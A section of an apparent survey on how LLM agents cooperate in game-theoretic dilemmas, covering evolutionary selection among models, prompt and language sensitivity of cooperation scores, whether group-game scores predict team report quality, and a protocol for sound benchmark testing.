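In a small population, luck also affects which agents spread. Suppose two of 12 users have tit-for-tat agents, the other ten have agents that always defect, and every agent plays every other once. The tit-for-tat agents average 10.9 points per match and the defectors 10.7. One user, chosen at random, then looks at another, also chosen at random. If the other user's agent averages d more points per match, the first user copies it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), the same rule that Pires and colleagues used for reputations. A defector's owner who looks at a tit-for-tat agent switches with probability 0.545, and a tit-for-tat agent's owner who looks at a defector switches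 with probability 0.455. In a single step, the number of tit-for-tat agents has an 8.3 percent chance of rising and a 6.9 percent chance of falling, and otherwise stays the same.

If copying continues until all 12 users have the same strategy, tit-for-tat takes over 56 percent of the time. When four agents start with tit-for-tat, it takes over more than 99 percent of the time. A single tit-for-tat agent earns less than the defectors at first, but its strategy still takes over 11 percent of the time, because if just one other user copies it by chance, tit-for-tat then earns more than defection.

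### Selection among CoopEval's models

Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of their six models and ran 1,000 replicator steps, using the payoffs from CoopEval's matches. On the scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the population's average score changed as follows:

| Game | Single round, before | Single round, after | Same partners, before | Same partners, after |
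|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.587 | 0.992 |

In single-round games, a model that sometimes cooperates gives away points and gets nothing in return. GPT-4o cooperated most often, so its share of the population fell, and the other models then had no model left to exploit.

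With repeated partners, selection favors cooperative models instead, because they earn the most when they meet one another. The low scores before selection came mainly from the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often opened with a selfish move. Against the final population in the public goods game, Claude and the two Gemini versions earn at least 1.49 of a possible 1.5 points a round, while the other three earn between 1.24 and 1.31. The rise from 0.587 to 0.992 therefore happened because models that cooperated well with one another displaced those that didn't, not because any model learned to cooperate.

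Exploiting others can also become less rewarding as the population changes. When players could sign contracts in the public goods game, Qwen initially averaged 1.78 points, more than the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.85. After selection, Qwen's payoff dropped to 1.47 and Claude's rose to 1.15. Across all four games, selection raised the average score from 0.801 to 0.999 with contracts and from 0.695 to 1.000 with mediators.

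These results are encouraging, but the starting population helps cooperators. Each model begins with a sixth of the population, so cooperative models have plenty of suitable partners from the first step. A few cooperators in a population of defectors might not be able to take over. The simulation also never introduces new models, such as one trained to exploit the winners.

Tewolde and colleagues didn't run selection on the versions with changing partners, because those matches don't yield a clear payoff for each combination of models. Selection might well reduce cooperation there, since Qwen out-earned the more cooperative Gemini versions in the public goods game.

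### Strategies passed down through generations

The replicator calculation only changes the proportions of existing models. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) also allows new strategies to appear. The LLMs it tested are now well out of date, but later work still builds on its design.

Twelve copies of one model each write a strategy for a donation game and start with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents are donors. A donor can give up any amount, and the recipient gets twice as much. Each donor sees information about the recipient's past behaviour, and no two agents meet twice. The six richest agents then survive, and six new ones write their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continues for ten generations.

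The prompt includes the rule that only the best-performing half of the agents will survive, so a donor who gives 4 units loses them and raises a rival's total by 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations nevertheless became more generous over the generations and ended with the highest scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash did not improve reliably, and GPT-4o's agents became less trusting and gave less. Results also varied between runs of the same model, apparently depending on which strategies the first generation wrote.

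Claude's later strategies contained increasingly elaborate rules for dealing with free-riders, including rules about how a recipient's own earlier partners had behaved. When Vallinder and Hughes added *costly punishment*, which lets an agent give up some of its own resources to reduce another's, Claude's populations scored higher still. Gemini's and GPT-4o's populations did not benefit. Punishment may help because withholding donations from a free-rider can make an agent look like a free-rider itself, as happened to Ana under image scoring. But it helps only agents that punish the right targets, and punishing the wrong ones leaves both sides with fewer resources.

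The experiment can't establish that selection made Claude's agents generous. New agents wrote their strategies after reading older ones, and Claude may tend to write a more cooperative strategy each time, whichever agents survive. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* and show how to test it. Their 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their instructions. In one market, wrong answers cost money, and a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's instructions replaced those of each bankrupt agent. In a control condition, the researchers chose at random both which agents to remove and which instructions to copy.

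Accuracy in the market rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In the control condition it rose from 38 to 67 percent, although this increase was not statistically significant with only ten runs. Rewriting alone may therefore account for about half of the improvement. The final 27-point difference between the conditions is better evidence of selection. A similar control for the donation game would remove agents at random instead of the poorest six.

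The type of game also matters. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* evolved the prompts of 50 GPT-4o agents, connected in networks, for 100 generations in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation persisted in English, French and Hindi, though its stability depended on the network and the language. The decline in cooperation among GPT-4o agents in Vallinder and Hughes's game is therefore not a general tendency of the model. GPT-4o agents may sustain cooperation better with partners they meet again than with strangers they know only from a record.

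### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

In their 2025 study of strategies that LLMs write in advance, Willis and colleagues also tested which attitudes would spread. They gave each of 12 agents an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and in every match the agent drew one of the 25 strategies the model had written for that attitude. The population then changed by a *Moran process*, in which one agent is copied at each step and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Agents that earn more are more likely to be copied. The process ends when all 12 agents have the same attitude. If attitude had no effect on payoffs, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

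Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models, running each condition 500 times. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the prompt described the game directly. Each move has a 10 percent chance of being flipped by accident.

| Model | Four of each attitude | Four of each, accidents | Eight of 12 aggressive | Eight of 12, accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
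| If attitude had no effect | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without accidents, aggression spreads poorly. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, aggressive agents earn 1.00 point a round against one another and 1.89 against cooperative agents. Cooperative agents earn 1.89 against aggressive agents and 2.98 against one another. They do better against both kinds of opponent, so their share of the population can grow even when they start as a small minority.

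Accidents remove most of this advantage, because they can set off retaliation among cooperative agents. With accidents and an aggressive majority, the aggressive attitude wins 52 to 63 percent of the time with the four newer models, not far below the 67 percent expected if attitude had no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resists an aggressive majority better than any other model, but only when there are no accidents.

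Zúñiga Bolívar's main result is that cooperation won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, when cooperative, neutral and aggressive agents started in equal numbers and there were no accidents. How rarely aggression wins is more informative than that count, because cooperative and neutral agents behave almost identically and which of them wins is often a matter of chance. One of the two exceptions was decided by 4 runs out of 500.

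The label "aggressive" can also mislead. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and revised its strategies, the aggressive attitude succeeded from a starting majority 59 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that such revision could make aggressive outcomes more likely. But the revised aggressive agents earn 2.43 points a round against one another, up from 1.00 before revision. They spread better partly because they cooperate more, and a population of only these agents would do fairly well.

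### Group size and population size

Two-player games are a favourable case for cooperation, because agents can single out a defector for punishment. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose agents played in groups of 4 or 64, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies, half for a user who wanted the best for the group and half for a selfish user. Users could copy the model and attitude of a higher-earning user, but not the exact strategy, because most people wouldn't know what rules their assistant follows.

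The three games were a public goods game, a collective-risk game in which half of the group had to contribute, and a *common pool resource* game in which players take from a shared stock that regrows more slowly when they take too much. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0 percent, the worst possible result for the group, to 100 percent, the best.

| Game | Groups of 4: users with the collective attitude | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users with the collective attitude | Groups of 64: welfare |
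|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, where the pot doubles, a contributor gets back half of each point in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in their makeup. If half of all users have the collective attitude, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, and their high earnings attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of them, so users with the collective attitude rarely get the high earnings that would attract imitators.

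In groups of 64, selfish GPT agents made up 65 percent of the population in the public goods game and 80 percent in the collective-risk game. Yet when GPT's strategies played only one another in the public goods game, mostly selfish groups came close to the worst possible result for the group.

A larger *population* can have the opposite effect. Huynh and colleagues studied the six-player climate game with agents that copied one another in populations of 6 and 30. With 6 agents, the whole population plays in one group, and selection gave the most weight to Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the others in its group. At 90 percent risk, groups chosen by selection reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if each model had been equally likely. With 30 agents, selection gave the most weight to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its fair share,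 at 50 and 90 percent risk, but still favoured Qwen at 10 percent.

The case described earlier, in which five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent end 2 units short of their target, shows why. At 90 percent risk, each Gemini agent can then expect 2 units and the Qwen agent 2.2, so others copy the agent that caused the failure. In a population of 30 with a single Qwen agent, however, a Gemini agent is grouped with it only 5 times in 29. The rest of the time the Gemini agent keeps 20 units, so it averages about 16.9 and has no reason to copy an agent that earns 2.2.

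In this example, adding one agent is enough to change the winner. With a population of 7, a Gemini agent averages 5 units, more than Qwen's 2.2. Huynh and colleagues found that the winner also changed at 7 or 8 agents with the measured payoffs. The winners were less stable under weak selection or when the researchers left out one model, so the ranking is less certain than the general effect.

Comparing agents across groups, rather than within one, shows what they lose when cooperation fails. A platform could therefore influence which behaviour spreads by deciding whose results its users see.

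### Competition between groups

If whole groups compete and successful groups get copied, cooperation within a group becomes an advantage. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested a related setup in which no agent copies another. Six agents running the same small model played prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions. In the first, everyone played everyone for a personal score. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other for a team score. The third kept the same teams, but teammates also played one another, and the prompt asked for both a high team score and a high personal score.

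| Model | Individuals only: cooperation rate | Rival team only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito 14B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Tonini and Galke conclude that combining repeated play with rivalry makes all the models except Cogito more cooperative. Their experiment can't show that rivalry itself had any effect, because it has no condition with teams but no rivals. The third condition also gives agents teammates whose points count towards their own goal. Two teammates add 6 points to the team's score if they both cooperate, but only 5 if one exploits the other. An agent that follows its instructions should therefore cooperate with teammates, and most of the increase in cooperation came from those matches.

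In the combined condition, the models also cooperated more in the first round, when the prompt hid who the opponent was. Qwen's rate was 0.39, compared with 0.27 when everyone played alone. But 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates, so an unknown opponent had a good chance of being on the same side, and the increase may not reflect greater trust in strangers.

Selection between groups seems to help keep agents prosocial. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which LLM prompts came to produce defection when selection acted on individuals, but continued to produce prosocial behaviour when it acted on groups.

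### Do people choose agents this way?

All of these simulations assume that better results attract more users, but they differ in how strongly. In the 512-user study, payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the copying rule is fairly weak. Even when one user has the best possible payoff and the other the worst, the worse-off user switches only 73 percent of the time, and the better-off user would copy the worse-off one 27 percent of the time. Willis and colleagues found that the strength of this rule affected their results, although larger groups carried more risk throughout. They also note that the model leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and anything users care about besides payoff. These would probably slow copying, and could stop it if payoffs differ little.

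Speed matters because the agents keep changing. In the replicator example, tit-for-tat took about 70 steps to grow from 20 to 99 percent of the population. If each step were a company's quarterly software review, that would take more than 17 years, and none of today's models would still be in use. The step size is arbitrary, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows why a population may never reach the state calculated for step 1,000. The first few steps could matter more to a buyer, and the published averages leave them out.

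Companies may also select agents for something other than success in dealing with other agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a second market that charged agents for each token they wrote and neither rewarded nor penalised wrong answers. Average answer length fell from 309 to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent because shorter answers contained less of the working that the model needed to get the sum right. The agents didn't know the payment rule and received no feedback, so none was deliberately exploiting it. Buyers who choose the cheapest agent could also unintentionally change how much agents cooperate, since the amount of reasoning affects cooperation in some models. Nobody has yet run that experiment with a social dilemma.

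Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a new generation could also represent a provider replacing a model or its instructions. A provider can do this for all its customers at once, whereas users copy one another in pairs. If its agents often deal with one another, the provider is harmed when they cooperate badly, much as a group competing with other groups would be. It may gain more from making them tougher if they mostly meet other companies' agents. None of these studies uses data from a real market, so they don't show which situation is more common.

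## Whether the scores are stable and predict anything

Simulations of copying treat payoffs measured under one prompt as a fixed property of each model. If another wording had changed the payoffs, a different model might have taken over. Scores from every test of reciprocity, reputation and group behaviour may depend on wording in the same way. A buyer needs to know whether a score reflects the model or the prompt, and whether it helps predict what the agent will do at work.

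### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues repeated their five questions with one of nine sentences added to the neutral prompt. The table gives the strategy closest to each model's answers.

| Added sentence | Resulting strategies |
|---|---|
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect in all five, with some hesitation in round one from GPT-5 and Llama |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always defect in four, grim trigger in Llama |
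| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always or nearly always defect in Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o; grim trigger in Llama; a looser win-stay lose-shift in GPT-5 |
| "Think about winning" | Much the same as the previous row |
| "Play like a pro" | Win-stay lose-shift in Claude, grim trigger in Llama, little change in the others |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always cooperate in Claude and GPT-4o, Forgiver in the others |
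| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Close to Forgiver in most, close to always cooperate in Gemini |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Much the same as the previous row |
| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate in four, Forgiver in Llama |

Some of this is obedience rather than instability, since an agent ordered to exploit its partner should defect. The third row is more troubling, because game theory already assumes that every player maximizes its own points, and in a game of several rounds that goal doesn't call for constant defection. Three of the models apparently treated a goal for the whole game as a goal for the next round, the same mistake that the reminder in SODE partly corrected in Qwen.

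The phrase "Play like a pro" states no goal, yet it led Claude and Llama to use different strategies. Llama would score as unforgiving on a benchmark whose prompt included such a phrase and as generous on one whose prompt didn't.

### The same personality in another layout

In their October 2026 audit, Ye and colleagues made a smaller change, to the format of the personality description they gave each model. It described a strategic player who maximizes long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, and they wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a two-column table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated in 98 percent of rounds with the paragraph and 23 percent with the list.

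The next table shows how many percentage points each layout moved the cooperation rate compared with the paragraph layout, ignoring direction. The figures for fixed partners are averages of the changes against four programmed opponents.

| Model | List, fixed partners | List, a copy | Table, fixed partners | Table, a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
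| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The versions aren't perfectly matched. The paragraph mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence, while the list puts it on its own line. But the table also puts it on its own line, in the same words as the list, and GPT-5.2 still cooperated with its copy 97 percent of the time. The wording alone therefore can't explain why GPT-5.2's cooperation collapsed with the list.

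Games between copies of a model can magnify a small difference, probably because one player's extra defections provoke the other's. They can also hide a large difference, as they did with GPT-5.2. It played almost identically with the paragraph and the table when it faced a copy, but its cooperation with fixed partners differed by 59 points on average between the two layouts.

Other changes had smaller effects. Describing defection as exploiting the other person raised cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 19 points, but had little or no detectable effect on the other three models. Presenting past rounds as sentences instead of a table, or adding summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points. The largest effect of these two changes in any model was 14 points, for Gemini, which could be due to chance.

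*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) seems to contradict this with results from a much larger set of 41 models. Rewriting the prompts for its group games shifted scores by an average of only 0.007 on a scale from the best group outcome (0) to the selfish equilibrium (1). However, the average would also be close to zero if half the models became more cooperative and the other half became less cooperative by similar amounts.

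### Stakes and languages

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes no equilibrium or best reply, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way. Han and colleagues tested whether LLMs do, using a prompt about two suspects under interrogation. They multiplied its penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by ten constants from 0.01 to 1,000.

All five models changed their behaviour. GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate ranged from 44 to 68 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 68 to 87, and Grok 4.20's from 27 to 91. Grok's range extends beyond every other model's at both ends, so a study that used a single scale could have ranked it last or first. The largest shifts came where the penalties were fractions. People also respond somewhat to the size of the stakes, so a shift isn't absurd in itself, but a cooperation rate measured at only one scale describes a model poorly.

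The scale also changed how the models responded to instructions. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini instead cooperated more when called cooperative. Gemini's difference went from 46 points in favour of the selfish prompt to 22 points in favour of the cooperative one.

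Han and colleagues also ran the game in five languages. Within every model, the effect of the scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and the language that produced the most cooperation differed between models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of language, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but then contain an instruction to maximize a reward.

*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) separated language from the other conditions more cleanly. Two copies of a small model played each other, each reading the game in one of eight languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Each language's score was the share of games won minus the share lost. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the gap between a model's best and worst language scores was 0.74 for Ministral 3, 0.25 for Gemma 4 and 0.03 for Qwen3.

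Winning is an odd measure for this game, since a copy can win by defecting against a cooperative one. Two copies draw if both always cooperate or both always defect, so Qwen's small gap may reflect stable play or just many draws. Invalid moves also count as losses if the model fails to correct them. Ministral's large gap shows that language affected the results, but it doesn't show in which language the model cooperates more.

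### The trouble with a famous game

The prisoner's dilemma appears often in the textbooks, lecture notes and research papers that models learn from. A model that recognises the game may repeat a strategy it has read about without working out whether it suits the situation. The same model may not recognise a real dilemma, such as a dispute over late deliveries, when there is no payoff table, so its score in the game may not predict how it would act there.

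The clearest sign of such recall comes from Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles. Mathematicians have known a complete winning strategy for it since 1901. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3 and Ministral 3 mentioned this strategy, and played its first move, much less often in Arabic and Hebrew. When the models did mention it in those languages, they had usually switched to the Latin alphabet while reasoning. A model that worked out the strategy each time wouldn't depend so much on the alphabet.

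In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 models contributed more to a public good when the prompt described an open-ended game than when it gave a fixed length. But they didn't stop contributing when the prompt identified the last round. Teo concludes that the models respond to the general type of game and don't reason from their position in it. Newer models can take their position into account, as GPT-5 did when it defected only in round ten.

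Researchers have several remedies, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels, such as L and R | A reaction to the words "cooperate" and "defect" | The model recognises the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 |
| Altered payoffs | A response tied to the familiar numbers | The model recognises the structure and applies a stock strategy |
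| An unfamiliar game | Recall of a published strategy for that game | Poor play comes from confusion about the rules |
| A comprehension check | Misunderstanding of the rules | The model understands the rules and recites a strategy anyway |

Pal and colleagues combined the first two. Their results with altered payoffs are informative because theory predicts which way the answers should change. GPT-5 became less tolerant when cooperating meant giving up more of its payoff, which a memorised strategy wouldn't explain. Claude's answers stayed the same, which is more consistent with reciting a memorised strategy.

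Ye and colleagues removed the game's name from two of their three descriptions, which hardly changed how most models behaved. But those two descriptions kept the standard payoffs and used some form of "cooperate" for the cooperative option, so the models could still have recognised the game. One of the two also described defection as the riskier choice, although defecting always earns at least 1 point and cooperating can earn 0.

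A more demanding test would keep the game's familiar form but change the payoffs so that the right answer is reversed. For example, both players could get 3 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and a lone defector gets 2. Cooperation then earns more whatever the partner does. If a model still defects in a single round, it must be reacting to the form of the game. Cooperation would be evidence that the model at least took the payoffs into account.

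Comprehension checks are worth including, but they can't replace the other remedies. In Huynh and colleagues' climate game, most models passed a comprehension check and still contributed when there was nothing to prevent.

### Resemblance, payoff or welfare?

Even if a score is stable, we need a standard to judge it against. When LLMs stand in for people, for example in a rehearsal of an experiment or a forecast of how the public will react to a policy, the right standard is how closely they resemble people. Matching the average isn't enough, because two groups can behave differently and still have the same average. If every model contributes 10 of 20 tokens, while half of the people contribute nothing and the other half contribute everything, both averages are 10.

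Teo therefore uses two measures that compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between two distributions in the share of players who contribute a given amount or less, which is 0.5 in this example. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change in contributions that would turn one distribution into the other, which is 10 tokens here.

In Teo's public goods game, four players each have 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. People start by giving about half and gradually give less, but the Qwen models' contributions stayed level or rose over ten rounds at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Raising the temperature spread out the models' choices but could not reproduce the stable differences between generous and selfish people. A model could match the human average over all ten rounds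 and still get the trend and the differences between players wrong.

Payoff is the better standard for an agent that acts for one company. By this standard, resembling people can be a fault, since the students in Hilbe's experiment gave up money to resist extortioners whose strategy could not change. A platform or regulator cares more about group welfare, the participants' combined earnings.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Pal and colleagues entered their models' reconstructed strategies in 15 round-robin tournaments, one for each experiment without a competitive or cooperative framing that was still a prisoner's dilemma. Claude won 12 and GPT-4o none. The next table uses the strategies from the main experiment, in games that last 100 rounds on average:

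| Standard | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs per round against all five models | 14.98 | 14.85 |
| The same, with a constant defector added | 15.48 | 15.84 |
| Average payoff of both players when the partner always defects | 1.75 | 1.02 |

Claude's small lead in the first row comes from its matches with Gemini, where it recovers after a bad opening. Adding a single constant defector puts GPT-4o ahead, because Claude keeps returning to cooperation and GPT-4o doesn't. Claude still scores higher on group welfare in the last row, but the defector receives more than the whole gain.

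GPT-5's defection in the last of ten rounds raises the same issue. It looks good when judged by payoff or by resemblance to people, but it made GPT-5 the worst of the five models for group welfare. Anyone who reports a benchmark result as one number is choosing which of these measures matters, and should state that choice.

### Do group games predict teamwork?

Kumar and colleagues carried out the most direct test of whether the scores predict anything. They measured how 41 open-weight models from twelve families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, behaved in six group games. They then had teams of the same models write scientific reports, and checked whether behaviour in the games correlated with the quality of the reports.

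In the standard version of each game, ten copies of a model form two groups of five. The researchers ran every game 50 times per model.

- **Weakest link.** Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort of all ten players, minus its own effort.
- **Common pool.** Each player takes up to 10 points from a pool of 100. What is left triples, and all ten share it equally.
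- **Common pool with sanctions.** Players can also pay 1 point to take 2 from a member of their own group.
- **Collective risk.** Players save or contribute over ten rounds. If contributions total less than 100, everyone has a 50 percent chance of losing their savings.
- **O-ring production.** Players take units from a shared pool to improve their own work, and the quality of each team's members multiplies together. Players get a reward only if both teams produce enough.
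- **Public goods.** Players keep their tokens, put them in a pot for their own group, or put them in a pot for everyone.

In the weakest-link game, 64 percent of results were near the best group outcome, compared with 0.5 percent in the common pool without sanctions. Larger models came somewhat closer to the best outcome overall, and reasoning versions were no more selfish than the others.

For the reports, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence. They prepared the data, built a model, evaluated it and wrote up the results, and a team could ask an earlier one for more work. The four tasks covered ecology, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers and mapping, and used artificial data whose true patterns the researchers knew. The teams on a project shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10, which paid for every token they read or wrote. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports for accuracy,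 quality and completeness.

The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, and 17,388 runs. It controls for model size, reasoning, and scores on three benchmarks that test instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. It also controls for the task, the budget, whether agents could see the budget, team size, and whether agents were prompted to think about what others believe. The table shows how a report's score, from 0 to 1, differs when a model is one standard deviation higher on a game measure and everything else is equal.

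| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool: amount taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common pool with sanctions: amount taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-ring: amount taken | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods: contribution to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

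The paper's intervals exclude zero for every association except the one of +0.043. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a cooperative disposition predicts team performance beyond general ability, but the signs of the associations don't support such a simple reading. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote more accurate but less complete reports, and models that gave more to their own group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete ones.

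The two largest coefficients for quality, +0.651 and −0.520, come from the same game with and without sanctions, so a model that takes a lot in one version probably takes a lot in the other. A model one standard deviation higher on both would have a predicted quality only 0.13 higher. The contrast may reflect sensitivity to punishment, as the researchers interpret it, but regressions also often produce large opposite coefficients when two measures are correlated.

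The O-ring result is the most consistent, with a negative sign in all three columns. Its meaning is less clear, because taking units is how a player invests in its team. A team's output is 1,000 times the share of the pool that remains, times the product of its members' qualities, and it must reach 50. A player who takes *w* units has quality *w*/10, pays *w* points and gets 20 if both teams succeed:

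everyone takes 5: 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵ = 23, so both teams fail and each player loses 5

everyone takes 6: 1,000 × 0.70 × 0.6⁵ = 54, so both succeed and each player gains 14

everyone takes 10: 1,000 × 0.50 × 1⁵ = 500, so both succeed and each player gains 10

Taking more helps the group up to 6 units and wastes resources beyond that. A single linear estimate can't show whether the models with worse reports took too much or just tended to invest more. The abstract says that models that invest in team production produce better reports, which is hard to reconcile with a negative estimate for investment itself.

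### How far the prediction goes

The intervals are probably too narrow. A model's game scores are the same in all of its conditions, so these comparisons have 41 independent cases, not 3,473. The number of conditions per model ranges from 6 to 179. The equation for the report scores has no term for similarities between runs of the same model beyond the measured traits. It also includes 11 model traits, six from the games and five controls, which is a lot for 41 cases.

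Kumar and colleagues checked whether the report scores had influenced their estimates of game behaviour. When they estimated the two separately, all 18 associations kept the same sign, though the common pool's association with quality shrank from 0.651 to 0.418. This check doesn't address the number of models. They also didn't fit the equation to some models and use it to predict others, which would be closer to what a buyer needs.

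They rightly call the results associations, since an unmeasured ability could improve both game play and reports. In one of their experiments, prompting agents to consider what others believe made them slightly more cooperative in the games, but it didn't improve the accuracy or quality of reports and raised completeness by only 0.023. The change in the games was small, so this is weak evidence against a causal link. A model's cooperativeness in the games also wasn't reliably related to how cooperative its language was in team discussions.

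The shared budget may also have created little conflict. At the paper's prices and average token counts, a run cost less than $0.50 for 39 of the 41 models, so even the smallest budget would usually have been enough. Budget size had no detectable effect on any of the three scores. The agents in each team shared one goal, and none could gain by letting the others down. The study is therefore better evidence about teamwork than about agents whose owners have competing interests. Its models are also smaller than the ones most companies would choose for such work.

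The games could still be useful as a quick screen for team projects. All six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one report, and about 20 repetitions gave stable estimates.

This doesn't validate two-player scores such as Δ_reg or ρ_drop, because the six games Kumar and colleagues used all involve groups. They note that earlier game studies had not tested whether such measures predict performance in realistic tasks. None of the two-player studies described earlier compares its scores with how deployed agents behave, so using a high Δ_reg to forecast how an agent will treat a supplier is a guess.

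Testing the guess would take many models. With 41 models, a correlation between a game score and later conduct would have to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With the five models in SODE, it would have to exceed 0.88.

### A protocol for a sound test

1. **Write down the claim first.** Ye and colleagues recommend stating what result must survive and which changes should matter to it. A longer game should affect cooperation, while bullet points shouldn't. If they do, the finding applies only to that layout.
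2. **Vary the wording.** Use neutral labels, at least two layouts, at least two payoff scales, and every language in which the agent will work. Run the test with and without a stated goal. Report the range of results along with the average, because opposite shifts cancel out.
3. **Choose partners that separate strategies.** Include one that always cooperates, one that always defects, tit-for-tat, one that defects once and then cooperates, and one that changes its strategy halfway through. Add copies of the model and other models, since self-play can exaggerate or hide a difference.
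4. **Repeat whole matches.** In the worst case, where a model either cooperates throughout a match or not at all, about 190 matches with each of two kinds of partner give a margin of 10 percentage points on the difference. With 100 matches each, the margin is 14 points, and with 30 it is 25.
5. **Calculate intervals from matches, not moves.** Han and colleagues do this by repeatedly drawing whole games at random from their data, which respects the dependence between rounds and between the two players. For a claim about a type of model, such as reasoning models, each model counts as one case.
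6. **Run reference strategies through the same test.** Always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift show what a score means, and whether the test can tell them apart. Give each strategy's own payoff and its partner's.
7. **Count unusable answers separately.** Both Ye and colleagues and Han and colleagues record an answer as defection if the program still can't read it after further attempts. This makes a model with formatting problems look selfish.
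8. **Check predictions on models left out of the analysis.** Choose the real-world outcome before looking at the game scores, for example the share of agreements an agent keeps when breaking them would pay.
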